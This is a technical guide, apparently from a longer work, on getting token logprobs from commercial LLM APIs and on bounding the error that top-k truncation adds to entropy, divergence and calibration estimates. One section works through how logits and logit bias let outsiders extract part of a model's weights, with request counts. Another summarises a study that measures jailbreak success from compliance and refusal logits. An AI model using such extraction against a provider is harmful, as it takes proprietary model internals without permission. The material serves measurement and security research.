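The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, doesn't mention logprobs. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, the API rejects requests that set the model's reasoning effort to "none". If OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule, which allows logprobs only at that setting, GPT-6.2 Astra can't return them. A directory is weak evidence, but a single request for logprobs would show whether the model returns them. The forum reply about Gemini covers only the 3.X models, so Gemini 4 needs a test as well.

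"Partly" in the fifth column means that the API can't score a text directly but there is a workaround. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), published when Google introduced logprobs, shows how to build up the text "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" one word at a time, sending each version to a model and reading the most likely continuations. A researcher could score a text in the same way, by sending everything before each token and looking for that token in the list of continuations.

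This takes one request per token. It also fails when a surprising token is outside the list, because only an upper limit on its probability is then known, and surprising tokens may be the ones the study needs to measure. A chat model treats the fragment as a message to answer, so its probabilities are for the first word of a reply, which may not be the next word of the sentence.

### How many endpoints return logprobs

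OpenRouter is a gateway to several hundred models from more than 60 hosts. Chauvin and colleagues found 813 endpoints on it and sent each one the letter "x", asking for one token in return, and 710 responded. They then repeated the request with logprobs turned on, and 164 endpoints, or 23% of those that had responded, returned logprobs.

The 23% figure counts each host's listing separately, so an open-weight model may be counted more than once, and the figure isn't the share of models that return logprobs. It also depends on whether a model is reached directly or through a gateway. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require requests for at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, while its own API still accepted requests for one. A researcher who sent a one-token request only through OpenRouter would have recorded a failure for a model that returns logprobs.

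The number of logprobs returned also depended on the host. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned 5, xAI returned 8, and the other hosts returned 20. A methods section that names the model but not the host therefore leaves k uncertain.

### OpenAI's rule about reasoning

A user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* observed that OpenAI had not offered logprobs for any reasoning model since o1-preview. OpenAI loosened this restriction with GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, which introduced a reasoning effort setting of "none" and used it by default. GPT-5 had defaulted to "medium", and GPT-5.5 returned to that default in April 2026. A script that doesn't set the reasoning effort may therefore get logprobs from GPT-5.1 but fail on GPT-5.5.

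OpenAI's documentation says that GPT-6 requests at any reasoning effort other than "none" must omit the logprob settings, temperature and top_p (which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens that together hold a given share of the probability). GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", which implies that they return logprobs at that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept it. According to the changelog entry of 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra supports neither logprobs nor custom temperatures, so a researcher can sample its answers repeatedly but can't choose the temperature.

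Setting the effort to "none" also changes what the study measures. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at "medium" effort by default, but logprobs collected at "none" come from the model answering without reasoning. A paper shouldn't report them as the uncertainty of GPT-6.1 Terra as people normally use it.

Even where the rule allows logprobs, a request can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users compared results from several models in March 2026. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, the most the tester tried. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 worked when asked for one alternative but gave a server error when asked for two. Later, a user got GPT-5.4 to work with 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Hsiao gives a maximum of 5 for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the limit may have changed between tests.

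Software that treats every successful API response as complete would save responses with missing logprobs without flagging them. The OpenAI interface in these tests has one field that requests logprobs and another that sets k. When a user set only k, the request succeeded but the response contained no logprobs. Another user requested only logprobs and received the value for the sampled token with an empty list of alternatives.

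Structured output causes a similar problem. This setting forces the model to write in a fixed format, such as a label inside a data record, which is convenient for the classification studies that tend to use logprobs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user sent "Hello!" to GPT-5.1 twice. The first response included logprobs for nine tokens. The second request added a required format, and the response contained an empty logprobs list. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs when given the same required format.

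The tests in March also raised a doubt about sampling. One user reported that GPT-5 models had previously run with top_p fixed at 0.98 and suspected that the API might now accept other values and ignore them. If so, the least likely tokens never appear in the samples, and a researcher who estimates entropy by averaging the surprisal of sampled tokens would get too low a value.

### Google's withdrawal

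Google has been less consistent. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user who tried an early version was told after three calls that they had reached the daily limit for requests with logprobs. Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, on 16 July 2025. Dong described one setting that turns logprobs on and another that requests between 1 and 20 alternatives.

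Access to logprobs was then intermittent. A user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a request that had worked the day before. Another user in that thread had been trying to use logprobs for almost a year and said access had moved between Google's two APIs, disappeared and returned.

The newer models followed the same pattern before losing logprobs. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until that day and now gave an error. This qualifies the "No" that Hsiao gives for both models. A study run on the previews before the change could have collected valid logprobs that nobody can now collect again.

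J_Kvt asked whether the loss of logprobs was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs to J_Kvt at the time.

Access to logprobs can also depend on the interface. Google's newer Interactions API lacks the two logprob settings, according to a user in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected the logprobs field for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A failed request through one interface therefore doesn't prove that the model's logprobs are unavailable through others.

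### A test to run before the study

A researcher can check most of this in an afternoon with a few hundred short requests. The requests should use the same host, interface, model name, reasoning effort and output format as the planned study, because changing any of these can remove the logprobs or reduce how many the API returns.

1. Request logprobs and count them. There should be one entry for every token of output, and each entry should include the alternatives. An empty list is a failure even if the API reports success.

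2. Vary k. Try 1, 2, 5 and 20, and record how many alternatives come back at each setting. If 20 fails, a smaller list may still work.

3. Sum the probabilities. Raise $e$ to the power of each logprob in the list at one position and add the results, counting the sampled token only once. The total should be no more than 1, apart from rounding. Include an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random English word, for which a good deal of probability should fall outside the list. If the total is still exactly 1, the host has probably rescaled the listed values, and the tail mass is lost.

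4. Check that the values are logprobs and not raw logits. A positive value can't be a logprob. Negative values need another check, described below.

5. Change the temperature, if the API allows it. Logprobs defined at temperature 1 should stay the same. If they move, the host is reporting probabilities after the temperature adjustment, and the study has to fix the temperature and report it.

6. Repeat an identical call at least 20 times and record how much each token's logprob varies.

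The numbers in Dong's introduction make a good exercise for the third step. The model classifies a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and returns logprobs of −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". The probabilities are 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to 0.990. The remaining tail mass of 0.010 is larger than the probability of "Positive".

But the request allowed only those three labels. If the host had calculated the probabilities after excluding everything else, they should have added up to 1. The figures may be only illustrative, but real output with this pattern would suggest that the host calculates logprobs before it applies the restriction. Researchers comparing the labels would then need to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

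In the fourth step, a sum below 1 does not prove that the values are logprobs. In the five-token example from the first section, the logits ran from 4 down to 0 and their exponentials added up to 85.79, so the exponentials could not be probabilities. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the model's distribution unchanged, but the values now run from −6 to −10 and their exponentials add up to 0.004. They look like the logprobs of five unlikely tokens, but they are still logits and cover the entire vocabulary.

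Researchers can test whether an API returns logprobs or logits by asking a question with only one plausible answer. If the model gives the same first token every time, that token's logprob should be close to 0, whereas its logit could be any number. They can also check the values by sampling repeatedly. At temperature 1, with no cut-off on which tokens can be sampled, a token with a logprob of −0.69 should come up about 200 times in 400 draws, give or take 20.

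The values themselves are also worth checking. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* complained that OpenAI's logprobs had been unreliable and quantized (rounded to a limited set of values). Others have asked about logprobs of −9999. This is presumably a placeholder, since it would mean a probability too small for any model to compute, and it makes any average that includes it useless.

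Repeated calls will usually give slightly different numbers, even if the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect how the hardware carries out and rounds the arithmetic. Successive calls may also go to different processors.

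The size of the variation limits what the study can detect. If a logprob varies by 0.05 between identical calls, that variation alone could explain a difference of 0.02 between two prompts that were each tried once. Averaging over repeated calls helps, and spreading them over several hours or days is better than sending them all at once, because calls sent together may share the same hardware.

### Why companies restrict access

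OpenAI's guide and changelog list which models return logprobs without explaining why the others don't. One of the company's error messages states that reasoning models don't support them, also without giving a reason. The reply to J_Kvt confirms that the Gemini change is intentional but doesn't explain it. The motives below are therefore inferences by outsiders, though the technical risks behind some of them are real.

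The best documented risk is that outsiders can work out part of the model. Call the model's hidden state $h$, its length $d$, and the matrix that turns it into logits $W$:

$$z = Wh$$

A logit vector may have 200,000 entries, but every logit vector the model can produce is a linear combination of the $d$ columns of $W$, so they all lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is usually a few thousand.

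A small invented example shows how logits can reveal a model's hidden dimension. Suppose the model has five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which produce the logits $(a,\; b,\; a+b,\; 2a-b,\; 0)$. The hidden state (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 5, 0), and (1, 2) gives (1, 2, 3, 0, 0). A third state, (2, −1), gives (2, −1, 1, 5, 0), which is the first vector minus the second. Every logit vector an outsider collects will be a combination of the first two, so the hidden dimension must be two.

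With a real model, the outsider collects more than $d$ vectors and counts how many are linearly independent. The outsider can also use these vectors to find the space spanned by the columns of $W$, which determines $W$ up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. Logprobs work nearly as well as logits, because converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same constant from every entry in a vector, which adds at most one dimension to the space.

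A top-k list shows only a few entries, but some APIs have let users add a bias $B$ to the logits of chosen tokens. That can lift any token into the list. If token $i$ has the bias and a reference token $r$ doesn't, then

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = z_i + B - z_r,$$

and subtracting $B$ gives the original difference between their logits. With k = 20, one request can measure 19 tokens against the reference. To find a hidden dimension of 4,000, an outsider needs slightly more than 4,000 tokens at slightly more than 4,000 positions, or about 840,000 requests. With k = 5, it takes about 4 million. A shorter list makes extraction more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

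*Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2024) both carried out extractions of this kind, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The risk was therefore public knowledge when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with 20 logprobs in April 2025 and when Google introduced its logprobs feature that July, so extraction alone doesn't explain why both companies offered logprobs then and restricted them later. A company can also block this kind of extraction and still offer logprobs, by removing the bias setting or by calculating the list before it adds the bias.

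Providers may also withhold logprobs to hinder distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Logprobs let the student learn the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens, as well as which token it picked. In the Australia example, a top-two list directly gives the probability of "Sydney" as 0.234. Estimating that from sampled text with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 1,800 samples. Withholding logprobs makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because developers can also train a student on the teacher's text.

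Logprobs may also reveal text that a company wants to hide. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to recover a prompt from a model's output. A hidden reasoning trace also precedes the answer, so the answer's logprobs might leak information about it in the same way. This might be why OpenAI makes logprobs available only when the model doesn't reason, but that is a guess, and technical convenience would explain the rule equally well.

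The forum user who complained about quantized logprobs suggested a less flattering motive for withholding them, which is to hide how much a model's output varies between identical requests. Logprobs do show this variation, and they also let outsiders detect unannounced changes to a model. It is not known whether any company has withheld them for that reason.

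## Measuring the error that a top-k cut introduces

A top-k list limits how much the missing tokens can change a result, so a researcher can often calculate the largest possible error without seeing them. For a multiple-choice answer, that error is usually negligible. Token entropy can be too low by half a nat or more when many continuations are plausible, and the divergence between two models may have no upper limit.

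### What the list fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose an API returns the k largest probabilities at a position, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_k$, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives the tail mass, $r$. An unseen token can't be more probable than $p_k$, or it would be on the list, and it can't have more than $r$, because no other probability is left:

$$0 \le p_j \le \min(p_k, r) \quad \text{for every unseen token } j$$

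The listed tokens contribute a known amount, $H_k$, to the entropy, and only the tail's contribution is uncertain:

$$H = H_k + H_{\text{tail}}, \qquad -r \log \min(p_k, r) \;\le\; H_{\text{tail}} \;\le\; r \log \frac{V-k}{r}$$

The tail contributes most when all $V-k$ unseen tokens are equally likely, and least when as few tokens as possible share its probability. If $r$ is much larger than $p_k$, the minimum occurs with about $r/p_k$ tokens of probability $p_k$ each, which together contribute about $-r \log p_k$. If $r$ is smaller than $p_k$, one token could hold the whole tail, and the minimum is $-r \log r$.

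Take a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a list of 20, a tail mass of 0.05 and a 20th probability of 0.002. At least 25 unseen tokens must share the tail, because none of them can have more than 0.002. The two limits are

$$-0.05 \log 0.002 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \log \frac{199{,}980}{0.05} \approx 0.76 \text{ nats}.$$

So 5% of the probability adds between 0.31 and 0.76 nats, and nothing in the list narrows that range. A rough guess at the vocabulary size is good enough for a closed model, because doubling the size would raise the upper limit by only 0.03 nats.

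The upper limit falls quickly as the tail shrinks. These values are for the same vocabulary and k:

| Tail mass | Most the tail can add to the entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 2.76 |

Very small tail masses are hard to measure because $r$ is the difference between 1 and a sum that is close to 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and its logprob shifts by 0.01 between identical calls, the calculated tail mass changes by about 0.009.

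The limits also assume that the list is a true top k. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), which presents a method for detecting false or unsupported output from logprobs, uses lists of the sampled token and the 19 most probable others. When the sampled token ranks below those 19, some unseen tokens may be more probable than it is. The cap on each unseen token's probability is then the probability of the 19th alternative, not the smallest value on the list.

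*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* has a smaller upper limit because its experiments let the decoder pick only from the 50 most likely tokens. In the example, spreading the tail over the 30 unseen tokens in that pool instead of 199,980 would lower the limit from 0.76 to 0.32 nats. That limit covers only the tokens the decoder can pick, but the model also assigns probability to tokens outside the pool, so a study of token entropy needs the larger limit.

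In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (May 2026) consider every full distribution that fits the list, which they call the identified set. They measure its width by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one group of tokens. They find that the width equals the tail mass, as long as there are enough unseen tokens for two distributions to put the tail on entirely different ones. In the example, one distribution could give 0.002 to each of 25 unseen tokens and another could give it to 25 different ones, which uses only 50 of the 199,980 unseen tokens.

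A tail mass of 0.05 therefore leaves the probability of any group of tokens uncertain by at most 0.05. Entropy is more sensitive to the missing tail because each token's term includes the logarithm of its probability, which is large in magnitude for rare tokens.

This result requires real logprobs. If an API returns logits, the tail mass is itself unknown, and the width of the identified set becomes

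$$U = \frac{(V-k)\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i \le k} e^{z_i} + (V-k)\,e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_k$ is the smallest listed logit. In the example, the width would rise from 0.05 to 0.998. Nie and colleagues calculated both widths for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on school maths problems. Averaged over 3,200 positions with k = 20, the width was 0.908 with logits and 0.176 with logprobs. Even with 100 logits it was still 0.809.

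The set can be narrower if the hidden model is a fine-tuned version of a known open-weight model. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no token's logit by more than a fixed amount, so the original model's logits put a tighter cap on each unseen token. This assumption failed in their experiments when the fine-tuning was heavy, and an outsider can't check it for unseen tokens.

### Two common repairs

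Most studies report a single entropy value instead of a range. To get one, *EAGer* rescales the list and *Certain but not Probable?* adds an "other" token. The two methods can be compared on a list that fits the example above. Its five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, the next five have 0.01 each, and the last ten have 0.002 each. These probabilities add up to 0.95 and contribute 1.51 nats, so the true entropy is between 1.82 and 2.27 nats.

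| Method | Estimate (nats) | How far below the true entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed terms only | 1.51 | 0.31 to 0.76 |
| Rescaling to sum to 1 | 1.54 | 0.28 to 0.73 |
| One "other" token | 1.66 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Lower limit using $p_k$ | 1.82 | 0 to 0.45 |

The "other" token leaves out the uncertainty about which unseen token comes next, given that one of them does. If $H_T$ is the entropy of the tail after rescaling it to sum to 1, the error is

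$$H - H_{\text{other}} = r H_T, \qquad r \log \frac{r}{p_k} \le r H_T \le r \log (V-k),$$

where the lower limit applies if $r$ is larger than $p_k$. Rescaling also removes the uncertainty about whether the next token is on the list at all. Writing $H_S$ for the rescaled entropy, its error is

$$H - H_S = \underbrace{-r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)}_{\text{listed or unseen}} + r\,(H_T - H_S).$$

*AdaKP* (2026), which uses top-20 entropies when training models to reason, drops the last $H_S$ to get a simple upper limit on the error. In the example that limit is 0.81 nats, a little above the true maximum of 0.73.

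Rescaling a true top-k list underestimates the entropy by at least $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.05 nats here. Entropy is average surprisal, and every unseen token has at least as much surprisal as every listed one, so including the tail can't lower the average. Rescaling also lowers the surprisal of every listed token by $-\log(1-r)$. The formula seems to allow an overestimate when $H_S$ is large and $H_T$ is small, and *AdaKP* gives the example of a nearly even list with one heavy unseen token, but a true top-k list would include that token.

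The same mistake appears in the documentation for version 0.4.0 of logprobe, a program that checks logprob data for missing probability and other problems. According to that documentation, rescaling can make the entropy estimate either too high or too low. The documentation for version 0.1.0 correctly called the rescaled entropy a lower bound.

The program also reports an "entropy bias", which a user could mistake for the error. This is the rescaled entropy minus the sum of the listed terms, both of which are too low. For a 150-token piece of creative writing by GPT-4o mini, the rescaled entropy averaged 0.94 nats and the listed terms 0.93, so the reported bias was 0.01. The average tail mass was 0.0115, and a tail of that size could have added as much as 0.19 nats.

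When k = 20 and the tail mass is below about 0.12, the estimate with an "other" token is always closer to the true entropy than the rescaled estimate. Rescaling can be closer when the tail is larger and the listed probabilities are nearly equal. A researcher doesn't need to choose between them, though, because the lower limit in the table's last row is at least as close as either and requires only the same list.

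The error from a top-k cut is largest when a model spreads its probability widely. *Certain but not Probable?* asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to make random choices, such as picking a book of the Bible, and compared the entropy of their output with that of a fair choice. A fair choice among 66 books has an entropy of 4.19 nats. A list of 20 tokens plus "other" has 21 entries, so its entropy can't exceed $\log 21$, or 3.04 nats. If every title were a single token, a fair model's entropy on that list would be only 1.52 nats, which is also the value reported for GPT-4.1.

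The books GPT-4.1 named had an average probability of about 0.4, so it was not choosing fairly, but the entropy alone could not have shown this. *Certain but not Probable?* describes its entropies as probably slight underestimates, but the shortfall is large for a nearly even choice among dozens of options. The lower limit using $p_k$ would give the correct 4.19 nats for the fair model, because if the 20th title has a probability of 1/66, at least 46 unseen titles must share the remaining probability.

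### Why divergence can have no upper limit

Kullback–Leibler divergence contains a ratio of probabilities, and the ratio can be as large as you like if the lower number is hidden. Suppose model P's top two tokens are "Canberra" at 0.64 and "Sydney" at 0.23, while model Q's are "Canberra" at 0.90 and "Melbourne" at 0.06. "Sydney" is hidden in Q, so its probability there could be anything from 0 to 0.04. At 0.04, its term in $D(P\|Q)$ is

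$$0.23 \log \frac{0.23}{0.04} \approx 0.40 \text{ nats}.$$

The term is 2.84 nats if Q gives "Sydney" a probability of one in a million and 4.43 nats if Q gives it one in a billion, and the top-k list doesn't rule out either probability.

The researcher can still compute a lower limit on the divergence by keeping the tokens that appear on both lists and merging the rest into one "other" token for each model, because merging tokens can never increase the divergence. Here "Canberra" is the only shared token, and "other" has probability 0.36 in P and 0.10 in Q, so the lower limit is 0.24 nats. This shows that the two models differ, but not by how much.

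Rescaling is a particularly bad fix when estimating divergence, because it assigns zero probability to Q's unseen tokens and can make the estimate infinite. In the other direction, the divergence from a rescaled list to the full distribution it came from is $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the tail mass. For a tail mass of 0.05, this is about 0.05 nats, however unevenly the tail is spread. A paper that reports a small divergence after rescaling should therefore state which distribution comes first in the divergence.

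Total variation is a safer choice when the research question allows it. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) shows that the total variation distance between a rescaled top-k list and its full distribution is exactly the tail mass, $r$. The proof concerns attention weights, but it applies to any softmax distribution. If a researcher compares two models using their rescaled lists, the measured total variation differs from the true value by at most the sum of the two tail masses.

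A top-k cut also introduces little error into some scores related to divergence. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) uses one in which the unseen tokens contribute products of probabilities instead of ratios. The difference in that score between treating the tail as one token and spreading it evenly over the vocabulary is about $\pi_{\text{tail}}(\mu_{\text{tail}} - \pi_{\text{tail}})$, where $\pi_{\text{tail}}$ and $\mu_{\text{tail}}$ are the tail masses of the two distributions. If they are 0.05 and 0.03, the difference is about 0.001 in size.

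### Tests on multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers

*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, April 2026) describes a direct test of truncation. Sneiderman ran four models with software that can return about 99,000 logprobs per position, then cut the lists to various lengths and recalculated the expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions. The error was the same for all lists of five or more tokens.

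Sneiderman used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a given margin. An ordinary significance test can't establish that a difference is negligible, because a small study may fail to detect a larger one. All four models passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.02.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper on the site of the machine-learning conference ICML, appears to be the finished version. It has the same number of self-hosted models, the same margin and 167 questions, the same number as in Sneiderman's post. Truncation changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006. Changing how the researcher combined several token probabilities into one confidence score changed it by 0.15 to 0.29, thousands of times as much.

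The paper also gives the reason. Multiple-choice confidence is usually an answer's share of the probability given to all the answer letters. Let $a$ be the total probability of the letters on the list and $m$ the total of the letters that are missing. For a letter with probability $p_A$, truncation changes the confidence by

$$\frac{p_A}{a} - \frac{p_A}{a+m} = \frac{p_A}{a} \cdot \frac{m}{a+m} \le \frac{m}{a+m}.$$

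If A, B and C total 0.97 and D is missing from a list whose smallest probability is 0.0001, including D would change the confidence in A by at most about 0.0001. Tail probability on tokens other than the four letters doesn't affect this confidence.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that, even with 200 logprobs per position, at least one valid answer letter was missing for 21% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and for 16% in the easier ARC-Challenge. The listed letters still held more than 96% of the answer probability in every combination tested.

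Yes-or-no judgements are just as robust to a top-k cut. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested a score based on the probability of a "yes" verdict, with three models and two sets of maths problems. Keeping only the top 20 or top 40 tokens changed the AUROC by at most 0.00009. Both verdict words were missing from the kept tokens for no more than 7 of 4,883 records in any combination. The "yes" probability was rarely far from 0 or 1. With Gemma 3 on the easier problems, for example, it was within 0.02 of one or the other for 96% of the records.

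The exception is when the model is about to write something other than an answer letter. If the listed letters have a total probability of 0.001, a missing letter with probability 0.0005 could change the confidence by up to a third. Checking $m/(a+m)$ reveals this problem, but checking the tail mass alone doesn't.

### How much probability is missing from open-ended text

In Sneiderman's 140 open-ended completions, the top 20 tokens left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. At every k, the missing probability was around a hundred times as large as for multiple-choice answers. The abstract of the finished paper covers only multiple choice, so the open-ended results still depend on the April post and its small sample.

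Shapiro and colleagues report more reassuring results. Across 12 models, the most likely token held 57% to 65% of the probability, the top five held 88% to 98%, the top ten held 93% to 99%, and the top 20 held 95% to 99.7%. The models mostly scored existing responses instead of writing their own, but only about 2% of the tokens in the responses fell outside the 19 most likely.

The two findings are compatible because Shapiro and colleagues report the probability mass captured overall, while Sneiderman counts positions. Suppose 80% of positions are missing 0.05% of their probability and the other 20% are missing 5%. The average missing mass is 1.04%, so the top 20 tokens hold about 99% overall, yet one position in five is missing far more than 1%. For one position in five to be missing more than 1%, the average must be above 0.2%, and even the best model in *HALT* exceeded that, at 0.3%.

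*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* supports this explanation. Across 180,000 tokens generated by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the median missing mass was below 0.0001 with only the top ten tokens kept. Most positions in a text have an obvious continuation, such as the rest of a word, and these pull the median down. The large tails occur where a model chooses between many reasonable words, and these positions matter most in a study of uncertainty.

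The missing probability also depends on the kind of text. In logprobe's examples, GPT-4o mini's top 20 tokens left out an average of 1.15% of the probability for creative writing, while a list of only five left out 0.10% for a factual answer and almost nothing for code. For GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, a list of five left out 30%, though that example has just nine tokens. The maths-trained model in the study by Nie and colleagues averaged 17.6%, far outside the range in *HALT*, so a researcher can't assume a typical value for an untested model.

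Shapiro and colleagues infer from the share of probability on the top-20 list that their top-20 entropies closely match the full-vocabulary ones. That doesn't follow at the lower end of their range, since the worked example also has 95% of its probability on the list and its rescaled entropy is 0.28 to 0.73 nats too low. Their detector can work despite this error because they train it on the truncated values and never need the true ones. Its overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.593 with one token to 0.661 with 15 and 0.670 with 20.

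### Rankings survive better than values

Several studies have found that truncated entropy correlates almost perfectly with exact entropy. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 for top-20 entropy. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.9999 for top-10 entropy on maths, reasoning and code.

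These are good reasons to use truncated entropy for ranking positions or responses. They are weaker evidence that the values themselves are accurate, because a consistent error doesn't lower the correlation, which would still be exactly 1 if every truncated entropy were 20% too low. Short lists also work better on these tasks than they would on open-ended prose, since maths and code usually have smaller tails.

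*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) checked a practical use of such rankings. It predicts whether an answer is right from summary statistics of the entropies along the response. Replacing the top 20 logprobs with the full distribution from Phi-3.5-mini typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002. The largest changes, around 0.03 on hard maths problems, were for skewness and kurtosis, which describe a distribution's shape and depend heavily on extreme values.

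A threshold can also work on truncated values if the researcher sets it using such values. *EAGer* starts a second continuation whenever the top-20 entropy at a position exceeds a threshold chosen by experiment for each model. The right threshold for full entropies would probably be higher, but *EAGer* never uses them. Reusing its threshold with a host that returns only five tokens would be a mistake, because the same distribution would usually give a lower entropy.

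### A safety measure that the top 200 could not recover

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, provide the clearest case of a measure that doesn't work on truncated output. They study jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. At each token, they compare the model's leanings toward compliance and refusal using two fixed lists of phrases. Each list comes to about 50 tokens for Llama 3.1. They average the ten highest logits in each list and subtract one average from the other.

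When computed from full logits, the measure's average over the first five tokens separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.77 across 720 responses from four models.

In May 2026, Park and colleagues simulated what an API user would see. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three types of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each, and kept only the k highest logits at every position. They then recalculated the measure from whichever words on the two lists remained.

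| Type of jailbreak | Refusal tokens visible, k = 20 | Compliance tokens visible, k = 20 | Correlation with full measure, k = 20 | Correlation, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns of conversation | 2.7% | 1.9% | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Optimized suffix | 3.2% | 2.6% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fictional scenario | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.07 | 0.39 |

With 20 tokens, the truncated measure had the same sign as the full one at only 52% to 58% of positions, compared with about 50% for guessing. Using 200 tokens helped somewhat for two of the attacks and hardly at all for the third.

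A researcher couldn't have predicted this from a small tail mass. A word with a probability of one in a million barely affects token entropy. But the safety measure averages logits, so if that word is among the ten highest in its list, it gets the same weight as a word with a probability of 0.3. A logit outside the top k can't exceed the lowest logit inside it, but it can be arbitrarily low, so the top k puts no useful limit on the result. Park and colleagues conclude that the method needs full logits or logprobs for the specific words on its lists.

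### When to trust a top-k result

A top-k result is trustworthy if the study's conclusion is the same at the lowest and highest values consistent with the lists. Checking this takes no additional requests, but how to calculate those values depends on the measure.

- **Entropy.** Calculate the lower and upper limits at every position and average each separately. Suppose one set of prompts has an average entropy between 1.20 and 1.45 nats and another has one between 0.60 and 0.64. The difference is between 0.56 and 0.85 nats, so the first set has the higher entropy wherever the missing probability went. If the two ranges overlap, the lists can't settle which is higher.
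- **A choice among fixed answers.** Multiply the number of missing answers by $p_k$, use $r$ instead if that is smaller, and take the result as $m$. The confidence is reliable if $m/(a+m)$ is much smaller than the differences the study is trying to measure.
- **Divergence, or an average of logits or logprobs over chosen words.** Trust the value only if every token that the formula needs is on the lists. For a divergence with tokens missing, report the lower limit and don't call it an estimate. An average of logits with words missing needs either the hidden values or another measure.
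- **Rankings and classifiers.** Use the same k throughout, cutting every list to the length of the shortest if hosts return different numbers. Then repeat the analysis on an open-weight model, with and without the cut, using the same prompts.

That last check is indirect for a closed model, because nobody outside the company can compare its truncated and full distributions. Researchers can still see its tail masses, and if these are much larger than the open-weight model's, the check's result doesn't apply to the closed model.

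A paper that relies on top-k lists should report k, the average tail mass and the share of positions where the tail mass exceeds 1%. The average alone would not show that the tail mass exceeds 1% at one position in five in Sneiderman's completions.

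## Estimating uncertainty when the API returns too little

No substitute recovers a closed model's full distribution at a reasonable cost, but some work well for narrower questions. Repeated sampling gives good estimates of the probabilities of common outputs. A model's stated confidence can help rank answers, although it estimates the chance that an answer is right rather than the probability that the model would write it.

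| Substitute | What it estimates | Requests | What the API must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives an output | 100 if its probability is 0.5, 100,000 if it is 0.001 | Text only |
| Stated confidence | The chance that an answer is right | 1 per answer | Text only |
| Forced choice | How strongly the model endorses a proposed answer | 1 per proposed answer | Logprobs of "yes" and "no" |
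| Surrogate model | The probabilities of a different model | None, after a check that the two models agree | Enough output for that check |
| Logit bias with logprobs | The full distribution at one position | About 10,000 | A logit bias that affects the returned logprobs |
| Logit bias with text | Whether a probability exceeds a threshold | 1 per threshold | A logit bias and control of the temperature |

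### Repeated sampling

If a researcher sends the same prompt $n$ times, the share of responses that contain an output is an estimate of its probability $p$. The standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error $e$, and solving for $n$ gives the number of samples:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}, \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}$$

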